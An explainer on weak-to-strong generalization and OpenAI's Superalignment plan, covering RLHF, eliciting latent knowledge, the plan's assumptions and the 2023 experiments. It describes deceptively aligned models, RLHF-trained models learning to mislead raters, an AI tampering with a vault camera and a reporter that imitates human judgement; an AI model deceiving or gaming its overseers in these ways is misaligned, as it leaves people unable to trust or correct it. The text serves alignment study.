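# Weak-to-strong generalization: how the research was meant to help align superhuman AI, and what became of the claim

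## Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on answers from a less capable model, performs better than the model that supplied the answers. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, named the effect in December 2023. Its paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), used small language models to supervise large ones. The small model stood in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system whose work no human can check. The team hoped that methods that succeeded in this setup would later help people align superhuman AI, that is, get it to do what people intend. The work was part of a larger plan in which the first AI able to do alignment research would align its successors.

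The reasoning behind that hope depends on where a language model's knowledge comes from during training and what human supervision adds to it.

### How people train an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which the network produces an output and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce any error.

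Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal about the world, because some knowledge of medicine or chess makes text about them easier to predict, but all it does is continue text plausibly. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had processed a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, but when asked for health advice, it would continue the text as a random internet user might. When researchers say that a model "knows" something its answers do not show, they mean roughly that the information is in the weights and that suitable training or a suitable prompt would bring it out. They call this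 elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

The usual tool for elicitation is finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In the simplest kind, each example has a label, the answer the model is trained to give, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a piece of code, or the best move in a chess position. Labels can be wrong, so researchers use a separate term, ground truth, for the correct answers.

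Many requests to an assistant, such as one for a short story, have no single correct reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with this by asking people to compare answers instead of writing them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers finetuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the finetuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers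 more likely.

In that last stage, the reward model replaced the contractors. It used their earlier judgements to score answers they had never seen. So RLHF already relies on generalization from limited supervision, even when every rater is competent.

The contractors preferred the finetuned model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size, 175 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a finetuned model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. Finetuning on a few tens of thousands of prompts is very unlikely to have taught the small model more about the world than the large one had already learned, so most of the gain presumably came from making better use of existing knowledge. The finetuned models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions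 in other languages, although both were very rare in the finetuning data.

This account, in which knowledge comes from pretraining and good behaviour from a small amount of finetuning, fits the models of 2022 better than those of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Burns and colleagues' argument assumes that supervision only has to elicit what the model already knows, which was easier to defend when they made it.

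### When the rater cannot check

RLHF needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A rater cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The rater can still pick a preferred answer, and the reward model will learn from that choice exactly as it would from a well-founded one.

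*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a milder form of this problem with ordinary models and questions. People judged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. On question answering, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the reward was specific to the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward. The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the task. When a model was optimized against a different reward, without the flaws of the one used in training, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiment therefore differs slightly from the case of the million lines of code, because these questions were within human ability and training still led the models to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

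Suppose a rater labels a hundred programs as safe or unsafe and gets ninety right. A model trained on those labels could learn to give the correct answer, which matches ninety of them, or to give the answer this rater would give, which matches all hundred. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it seems to favour imitating the rater, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a model that fits flawed labels perfectly will reproduce the flaws and do no better than its supervisor.

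The 2023 work rests on the expectation that a model can do better than its rater, because real finetuning uses limited data and starts from a network that pretraining has already shaped. If that network has some internal representation of whether code is safe, a modest number of roughly right labels may be enough to train the model to use it, whereas the model would have to learn the rater's particular pattern of mistakes from scratch. Burns and colleagues' intuition is that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. This could easily be wrong for a given model and task. A superhuman model trained on a great deal of human writing might represent "what a person would say here" at least as clearly as the truth.

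### The problem before 2023

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge a stretch of driving. Neither method works for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because no single person can understand enough of the situation to judge, and waiting years for the consequences would make training very slow. Developers then use a measurable substitute, such as user satisfaction, but a system that maximizes satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

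Their proposal, iterated amplification, makes the supervisor stronger. A person facing a hard question breaks it into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and assembles an answer from the replies. The model then trains on these answers. The improved model is a better assistant, so the person can answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. This is one of the methods researchers now call scalable oversight, which strengthen the supervisor so that its judgements stay reliable.

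The 2018 experiments used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into one about the first 32 and another about the next 32. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained directly on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example splits, compared with tens of millions of examples for direct training. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting, with no human involved, and the researchers said the results did not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

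Cotra's 2021 post was partly a reaction to work of this kind, which was either theoretical or confined to toy settings. She wanted researchers to practise on real models that were already "narrowly superhuman", meaning better than some people at some task. In her test design, which became known as sandwiching, the model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another. For health advice, the two groups could be laypeople and doctors. The laypeople try to get the model to perform as well as it would with the doctors' guidance, using whatever tools and procedures the researchers can devise. The training can't draw on the doctors' knowledge, so the doctors take part only at the end, to show how close the laypeople got.

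Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022, summarized in *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Non-experts who could consult a chatbot answered multiple-choice exam questions and, under a five-minute limit, questions about short stories. The chatbot alone did much better than unassisted people, and people with the chatbot did better than both. Correct answers from the datasets took the place of the experts.

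Sandwiching only works while somebody better than the model is available to check the result. Cotra acknowledged this, but assumed that techniques that let less capable people match more capable ones, across several domains and levels of ability, would have a good chance of still working once the model passes the best humans, since she saw no particular reason for them to stop there. One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* was much less hopeful, and compared the setup to a business owner who knows what the business needs working with a lawyer who knows how to write the contract. Centuries of practice, the commenter argued, have produced no reliable way for such a pair to match an owner who is also an expert in contracts. The same commenter expected projects that judge success by human feedback to yield work that looks good to supervisors without being good. Cotra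 agreed that this was a major problem, though she thought a successful sandwiching experiment would have to go beyond plain human feedback. The objection is strongest once the model passes the best humans, because no expert is then left to identify work that only looks good.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that Christiano had founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) in December 2021. The report illustrates the question of which rule a model learns by imagining an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for sequences whose predicted footage people like. Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the camera so that it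 shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

To predict the faked footage accurately, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, so the system contains information that the screen doesn't show. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on simple cases they fully understand and hope that its answers stay truthful in cases they cannot follow.

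Two different reporters would pass that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the vault into human terms and reports the theft. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that the diamond is safe. Their answers are identical in the simple cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it fits the labels better by copying those mistakes.

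Obvious fixes are hard to make reliable. The Alignment Research Center ran a prize for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* discuss one family of them, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more or depend more closely on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can meet that requirement by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick, more or less by chance, one of the situations a human viewer would consider possible. Where simulating a human is much simpler than translating honestly, this trick is simpler too, so a preference for simple solutions would not rule it out.

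The argument alternates between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for any conceivable case in which the strategy fails. Because a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely, the argument establishes that training on easy cases comes with no guarantee, but leaves open how often real networks become human simulators. Burns and colleagues set out to measure something close to that. They kept the outline of sandwiching but replaced the laypeople with a small model, so that they could test any pair of models on any task with known answers, quickly and without recruiting anyone.

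### Theories of impact

Research of this kind is supposed to reduce a risk that does not yet fully exist, so its value depends on a theory of impact, the chain of steps by which the research would reduce that risk. The experiment usually does not test those steps. Ouyang and colleagues showed that human feedback makes GPT-3 follow instructions better, and no later discovery about superhuman systems can change that result. They also called finetuning with human feedback a promising direction for aligning language models with human intent. Extending that claim to models whose work people cannot judge requires assuming that human ratings remain informative, which they would not for the million lines of code.

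Cotra gave three such chains for her own proposal. Practice on current models might build up know-how and infrastructure, give the world more helpful AI advisers in the run-up to superintelligence, or uncover a lasting solution to alignment. One objection she anticipated was that a model could behave well in training and turn on people later. She accepted that this weakened the third chain but argued that the other two still held.

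The premise of the 2023 experiments that most needed support was that a small model supervising a large one resembles a person supervising a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues noted that pretraining does not specifically teach today's large models to imitate small models' errors, whereas a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a system may therefore copy its supervisors much more easily, so a method that prevents imitation in the laboratory could still produce a human simulator in practice, even if all the original paper's results are correct.

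## The 2023 plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, five months before the weak-to-strong paper came out. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), assumed that methods such as RLHF would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It would count them as solved only if it could also convince other machine learning and safety researchers that they were.

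The team planned to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does the work of people who study alignment. It would then run this system on vast amounts of compute (processing power) to align stronger and stronger successors. To align the automated researcher itself, the team wanted a training method that works on tasks people find hard to evaluate, along with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

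OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over the four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, Leike told Daniel Filan that "secured" covered everything the company could already use or had on order. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount.

### Why a researcher looked like the easier target

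Leike did not know how to align a superintelligence and thought that nobody else did either. He suspected that a real solution would look very different from current methods and might include mathematical guarantees about a learning algorithm. Aligning a system about as capable as its trainers was a more modest goal that might be achievable by extending existing methods. He called such a system a "minimal viable product" for alignment. It would first work out how to align its next version, which would do the same for the version after that, until some later system could work on aligning a superintelligence.

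The plan only works if people can judge the research they get back. Leike thought judging research was much easier than producing it. Recognizing a good idea in a paper takes far less effort than having the idea and running the experiments, and peer review, though flawed, gives a lot of information quickly. When Filan pointed out that alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research is, Leike took this as a sign of a hard problem and an immature field, but he still held that evaluation was easier. His comparison with peer review has a weakness, because most authors are trying to be right, while Leike himself worried that a capable AI system might present results so that people who acted on them would give it more power.

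He also wanted to be able to expand alignment research by adding compute. The team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to pass a hundred within the four years, whereas a company can add automated researchers by buying more processors. For a large gain, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people soon limits total output. If people still do 1% of the original work, output can rise at most a hundredfold.

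An internal research tool, unlike a chatbot, does not have to compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could train it in a safer but less efficient way. Leike suggested, for example, rewarding the system only on small, self-contained tasks, such as proposing the next experiment after a given paper, and combining the results. A system can do such tasks well without having long-term goals of its own.

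Filan doubted that the work could be divided so neatly, since choosing the next experiment well requires some view of the whole project. His more basic objection was that an AI that is creative, can plan, and understands in detail how AI systems go wrong already sounds dangerous. If people knew how to align such an AI, it was unclear what problem would be left for it to solve. Leike replied that nobody could know in advance which skills would appear first. OpenAI could measure how good a model was at, say, copying its own weights off the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped with research. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had acknowledged that even the least capable models that could help might be too dangerous if not properly aligned. The models of 2023 were too weak to settle the question. Leike's team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's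 best model, on alignment research and found it not smart enough to be of much use.

Working back from mid-2027, Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before.

### Four steps

Leike had not always wanted to rely on generalization. Neural networks often do badly on tasks that differ from their training data, and researchers understand poorly why, so he had preferred to keep the tasks people check as similar as possible to the tasks they don't. By July 2023, a new group led by Collin Burns was asking whether researchers could come to understand generalization well enough to depend on it. The weak-to-strong paper came from this group, and in an appendix Burns and colleagues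 set out how their work fitted into Leike and Sutskever's plan:

1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine learning research, and alignment research in particular, the goal is to align it well enough to do that work safely and productively.
2. Developers align this model with the most scalable techniques they have. The candidates are RLHF, constitutional AI (which uses feedback from an AI applying written principles), scalable oversight, adversarial training (on inputs chosen to make the model fail) and weak-to-strong generalization.
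3. They check the result with the best available tools, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network.
4. They give the model a large amount of compute to research how to align vastly smarter systems, and repeat the process with more capable models from there.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to step 2. Burns and colleagues thought RLHF was unlikely to be enough for this step, because the first model able to automate alignment research would probably be "qualitatively superhuman along important dimensions". The July announcement described a less capable, "roughly human-level" system, but both descriptions could fit a model with uneven skills. Leike expected such unevenness, and noted that language models already knew more facts than any person but were poor at arithmetic. Human feedback might then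 be enough for skills in which the model is no better than its trainers, and weak-to-strong methods would be needed for the rest.

Step 2 lists several techniques, so the plan could still succeed if weak-to-strong training failed. It could also fail at step 3 or 4 even if that training worked well.

### What people would elicit, and how they would use it

Burns and colleagues listed several judgements that weak labels might elicit from such a model:

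- whether something an AI system does puts human lives or well-being at risk;
- whether a statement in ordinary language is true;
- whether the system has faithfully followed a user's instruction;
- whether a piece of code has serious security flaws or hidden backdoors, and is safe to run.

Ideally, developers would elicit several of these and check that the answers agree. If a model rates a program as safe to run but also rates "this program sends the user's passwords to a stranger" as true, at least one judgement is wrong, and people can see this without understanding the program.

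In the best case, a judgement elicited in this way would be robust enough to serve as the reward model in RLHF, which is a demanding use. Suppose developers train a programming model to write code that the elicited judgement rates as safe. If some kind of dangerous program is wrongly rated as safe, the model may well produce such programs during training and be rewarded for them. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary code could therefore still be a poor reward, because training moves the model away from ordinary code and towards code that the classifier wrongly rates as safe.

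At the other extreme, people could use the model as an oracle and question it by hand. Its mistakes would do less harm because no other model would learn to exploit them in training. Burns and colleagues thought that even an oracle that was not entirely robust might help researchers find a better solution. They left open whether the reward-model version was feasible.

### Six assumptions

The appendix ends by listing six assumptions behind the plan. Burns and colleagues called the list incomplete and did not claim that the assumptions hold by default. They wanted researchers to test the assumptions, work to make them true, or limit the damage if they turned out false.

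They first assume that pretrained base models will be highly intelligent but not highly agentic, with no long-term goals and no deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Such a base model could give the answers its supervisors hoped for and still act against them once the stakes were high enough. Weak-to-strong training would appear to succeed, the checks in step 3 would be the only protection left, and step 4 would hand alignment research to a model working against its supervisors.

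Leike defended this assumption by arguing that networks tend to learn simple ways of predicting text before complicated ones during pretraining. Simulating an agent with long-term goals is complicated, so it should come late. Filan countered that much of the text comes from people who do have long-term goals, such as scientists writing papers to advance a project or a career, and that a model might pick up the goals along with the writing. Leike agreed that this could happen and said that researchers should measure it. His argument also covers only pretraining, not goals that a model might acquire in later reinforcement learning, which has become a larger source of capability since 2023.

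Burns and colleagues' second assumption is that either a small amount of optimization against the elicited judgements will be enough to solve alignment, or researchers can make the judgements robust to a large amount. If neither is true, training produces outputs that score well without being safe or honest, much as the RLHF-trained models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became more convincing without becoming more accurate. People might still be able to use the model as an oracle.

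The third assumption Burns and colleagues make is that the model has some concept, such as honesty, that would be enough to build alignment on. The concept must extend to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and it must be natural enough to the model for weak supervision to bring it out. Weak supervision can't elicit a concept the model lacks. Even if the model has the concept, training may instead produce the human simulator described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* if a simpler concept, such as "what a person would say", fits the labels about as well.

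Filan raised a version of this worry. He had no compact rule for how a superintelligence should behave, so he doubted that a model could extract one from what he had written. Leike answered that the model would be good at predicting what Filan would think of a given situation, and that the hard part would be getting it to act on this knowledge. That is a reasonable answer about what people want, but it does not help much with cases that people misjudge, because predicting a person's verdict is what a human simulator does. The plan needs the model to have a separate concept of what is true or safe, and Leike's answer gives no reason to think that concept would be easy to elicit.

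Fourth, Burns and colleagues assume a gradual takeoff, in which somewhat superhuman models exist long enough before superintelligence for people to use them to finish the alignment work. If AI improves too fast, the automated researcher has no time to do its research, or superintelligence arrives before people have aligned a model that could help with it. Leike himself thought a fast takeoff "reasonably likely". He saw this as another reason to build automated researchers, since only they could do thousands of years' worth of work in a week. He also thought the most alarming scenario, in which an AI improves its successor almost at once, left out practical delays, because large pretraining runs take months and the existing system could work on alignment in the meantime.

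He also argued that automation would help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment started with far fewer people. This holds if both receive similar amounts of AI labour. If the amount of labour depends on compute, the outcome depends on how a company divides its compute between the two, so the 20% pledge was important to the plan.

The fifth assumption is that moderately superhuman models will be enough to solve alignment. Burns and colleagues suggested, as an example, that people might only have to bridge a gap of four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in effective compute. Effective compute is the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. The models in their experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude, so a gap of four is within the range they studied. If the first useful automated researcher has to be much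 further ahead of its supervisors than that, their results would have to hold far outside the conditions tested. The comparison is loose because the scale measures distances between models, and nobody knows where a human supervisor belongs on it.

Finally, they assume that people need not answer hard philosophical questions about human values, or about how to combine different people's values, before aligning a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes". Leike's team likewise worked on how to align one AI system to one set of values. He considered deciding which values to use, and by what process, an important but separate problem. If the assumption is false, a researcher that is honest and follows instructions could still cause a catastrophe because its instructions left out something essential. Step 2 would then have to wait for answers to these questions,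 which would be unlikely to come by 2027.

### The argument in numbered form

The four steps, the six assumptions and Leike's reasons together amount to an argument with eight premises:

1. The first AI systems able to automate alignment research will do work that people cannot reliably judge, so ordinary human feedback will not be enough to align them.
2. Such a system will already have concepts of truth, safety and faithfulness to instructions that people would endorse if they understood what it understands.
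3. Training on people's limited and sometimes mistaken labels can elicit these concepts, instead of teaching the system to copy the mistakes.
4. Experiments in which small models supervise large ones show which methods achieve this, because their results carry over to people supervising a moderately superhuman system.
5. The system has no long-term aims that would lead it to undermine its training.
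6. The elicited judgements are reliable enough for their intended use, whether as a reward model or as an oracle.
7. People can confirm that the resulting system is safe enough to be trusted with research, without first settling what human values are.
8. The system then produces sound alignment research, and people recognize it as sound, before much more capable systems arrive.

The conclusion is that research on weak-to-strong generalization today can help people align superintelligence.

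Experiments with pairs of models can test the third premise directly, at least for current models. They give only indirect evidence about the fourth, since no one can yet compare the results with those for a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues knew of two differences from the superhuman case that might make their results too optimistic. Future models may imitate their supervisors more easily than current ones do, and the strong models in the experiments may have picked up human-level answers to the test questions from their pretraining text. The eighth premise's requirement that people recognize sound research comes from Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, and is not among the six assumptions.

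The plan succeeds by this route only if all eight premises hold. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all eight would be about 43%. This figure illustrates how small doubts add up over a long argument, but it is not an estimate of the plan's chances, because the premises are related and developers could replace a technique that fails. Leike's 85% was for "some version" of the plan, which allows for such replacements. But Burns and colleagues warned that alignment plans that look different often depend on closely related assumptions. If the third premise fails, for example, scalable oversight might still align the automated researcher, but switching to it does not help if superintelligence arrives too soon for anyone to use that researcher.

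### Claims that depend on less

Burns and colleagues also claimed that their setup let researchers measure progress on the problem now, even if the whole plan did not work. In a talk shortly before the paper appeared, Burns divided earlier alignment research into two kinds. Theoretical work addressed problems expected from future systems but had no experiments to correct it, while most empirical work studied problems that present models already have. He hoped that supervising a large model with a small one would let researchers study a central future problem experimentally. The first results left room for improvement, since the large models did better than their small supervisors but usually fell well short of what they could do with correct labels.

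The measurement depends on having correct answers to compare with. An audience member asked Burns how anyone would know, with real human labels and no answer key, that a model had generalized in the way the labellers intended. Burns said that most of the answer was future work. He suggested checking how many ways of generalizing fit everything the developers had told the model. If several fit but make very different predictions, people should not trust the one they got. Progress in the laboratory therefore counts towards step 2 of the plan but leaves much of step 3 undone.

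Burns and colleagues also expected the research to be useful with existing models. If people could align GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only as good as GPT-3's, alignment would immediately become cheaper and simpler. They wrote that if their findings never proved useful on current models, this would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. They did not claim that success on current models would show they were on the right track, since a method can work well today because of some feature that future models will lack. They thought that empirical alignment research often went wrong by putting present usefulness first.

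Outside researchers could take part without access to OpenAI's largest models. Burns and colleagues released code for the experiments on 14 December 2023, and OpenAI opened a $10 million grants programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The programme covered weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and other topics, and included more than $2 million that OpenAI had first planned to award as prizes for work building on the paper. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, which received a grant, reported an acceptance rate below 2% in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024).

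## The first experiments, December 2023

The plan to automate alignment research assumed that flawed human labels could bring out knowledge a strong model already has. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on pairs of language models.

### Three finetuning runs and one score

For each task, the researchers went through three steps:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on half of the training examples, using correct labels. This model was the weak supervisor, and it then labelled the other half.
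2. They finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which roughly represents the best the large model can do on the task.

The weak supervisor never labelled examples it had trained on, because it would have got too many of them right. For the same reason, the researchers kept related examples, such as questions with the same premise, in the same half of the data.

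All three models then took the same test, and the researchers calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 possible percentage points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1. Researchers still use the measure. In 2026, Anthropic used it to score alignment experiments that its Claude models had carried out.

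PGR is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the strong ceiling 62%, a student at 61% has a PGR of 0.5, and one point more or less moves it to 1 or 0. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score near 60% by about a point and a half, so a PGR calculated from such a gap means very little. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, left out four datasets on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all almost perfect. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid if the supervisor does better than the ceiling. With the supervisor at 62% and the ceiling at 60%, a student at 61% would again have a PGR of 0.5, even though it did worse than its supervisor.

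Two students with the same PGR can also make very different mistakes. For example, two students could each score 75% on a test of 1,000 programs, half of them dangerous. One catches every dangerous program but inconveniences programmers by rejecting 250 safe ones. The other approves 250 dangerous programs. With the same supervisor and ceiling as before, both students have a PGR of 0.5. Anyone using such a student as a safety check would have to count the two kinds of error separately.

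PGR also does not show whether the weak labels were worth using. The weak supervisor learned the task from correct labels, and developers could train the strong model on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the error of a strong model trained only on the available correct labels divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If this ratio is below 1, the developers would have done better without the weak supervisor.

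### Models and tasks

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but came in many sizes. The largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The family does not include the older models GPT-2 (from 2019), GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of the family that is about as capable as GPT-2.

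Burns and colleagues chose three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense, science and the mood of tweets. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no problem. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. They balanced the two classes so guessing would score 50%. The weak supervisor's labels were probabilities, so the student also learned how sure the supervisor was.

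The second task was solving chess puzzles. A model read the moves of a game as text and had to write the best next move. There are many possible moves, so a guess is almost always wrong. The researchers trained each weak supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and each student on another 50,000, and tested them on 5,000 more. The pretraining data already included many chess games, all between fairly strong players, but those players had not always made the best move.

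The third task came from the data OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Given a conversation and two possible replies, a model had to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. This task was the closest to alignment, because RLHF depends on a reward model that makes such predictions. The rater's choice counted as the correct label, so the experiment measured how well a student recovered ordinary human judgement from a small model's imitation of it. The researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it to train an assistant.

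While developing its methods, the team checked their results against the correct answers many times, which could have led it to choose methods that happened to suit the test. To limit this risk, it adjusted training settings only on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and kept GPT-4 and the other datasets for later.

### Plain finetuning

The student did better than its supervisor in almost every combination of task, supervisor and student, even when the researchers simply finetuned it on the supervisor's labels. The margin depended heavily on the task.

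On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. These figures are medians across datasets, and results on individual datasets varied widely.

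The paper gives two different figures for how much of the gap plain finetuning recovered when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The figure in the introduction is about half, typically, for GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model. A later passage gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The figures may refer to different supervisors, but the paper does not reconcile them, and the choice between them affects how large the later improvements look.

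Weak-to-strong generalization worked less well in chess than in language tasks. With the smallest supervisors, performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students perform worse than the same model without finetuning. If people supervising a superhuman system are more like the chess supervisors than the language ones, a more capable model would use less of its knowledge.

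Reward modelling had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Accuracies on this task ranged from about 60% to 72%, so 10% of the gap was at most about one percentage point. The ceilings were probably low partly because people often disagree about which of two replies is better.

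### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not help with the real task. Usually it memorizes particular examples after training on them repeatedly. A student with a weak supervisor can overfit during its first pass through the data, because the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn without seeing any example twice.

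Burns and colleagues tracked the students' true accuracy during training. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had completed one pass through the training data. During that decline, the student was still getting better at predicting the weak labels.

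The researchers also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor on the test. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. If a student agrees with it on 85, at least 15 of the shared answers must be wrong. With plain finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some of its errors.

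An apparent remedy is to stop training when true accuracy peaks. This typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and about 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels.

But choosing this stopping point requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. If they had enough of them, they could also train the model on them. Burns and colleagues called this kind of stopping "cheating" and used it only to show how much overfitting reduced performance. They added that their best scores might be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be an overestimate. People could instead stop when the student best matches a separate set of weak labels, but this works less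 well because a student that has learned the supervisor's mistakes matches those labels better.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful method on the language datasets made it easier for a student to disagree with its supervisor. Ordinary finetuning reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from the labels. The researchers added a second term, which measures how far the predictions are from the student's own current verdict:

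L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here *f* is the probability the student gives to "yes", and *w* is the probability in the weak label. The student's verdict, *h*, is 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard loss that is smallest when the prediction equals its target. The weight α determines how much the student's own verdict counts. Together, the two terms are equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α) · *w* + α · *h*.

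If the weak supervisor assigns a program a 30% probability of being safe and the student assigns it 90%, plain finetuning pulls the student towards 30%, so it learns to classify the program as dangerous. With α at 0.75, and the student's 90% above the threshold, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. This target slightly lowers the student's confidence, but the student still classifies the program as safe.

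The researchers started α at zero, raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, and then held it at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The early phase presumably matters because a base model doesn't yet represent the task as a yes-or-no question and has to learn from the weak labels what to answer. Once α reaches 0.75, if the student's verdict is "yes", the target for "yes" stays at 75% or higher, however confident the weak label is in "no". From then on, training strengthens whatever concept the student has learned, whether or not it is the intended one.

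The researchers adjusted the threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". This kept the student from drifting towards giving every example the same answer, but it also gave the student information about how common each answer was. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few. The researchers considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes tasks such as writing code.

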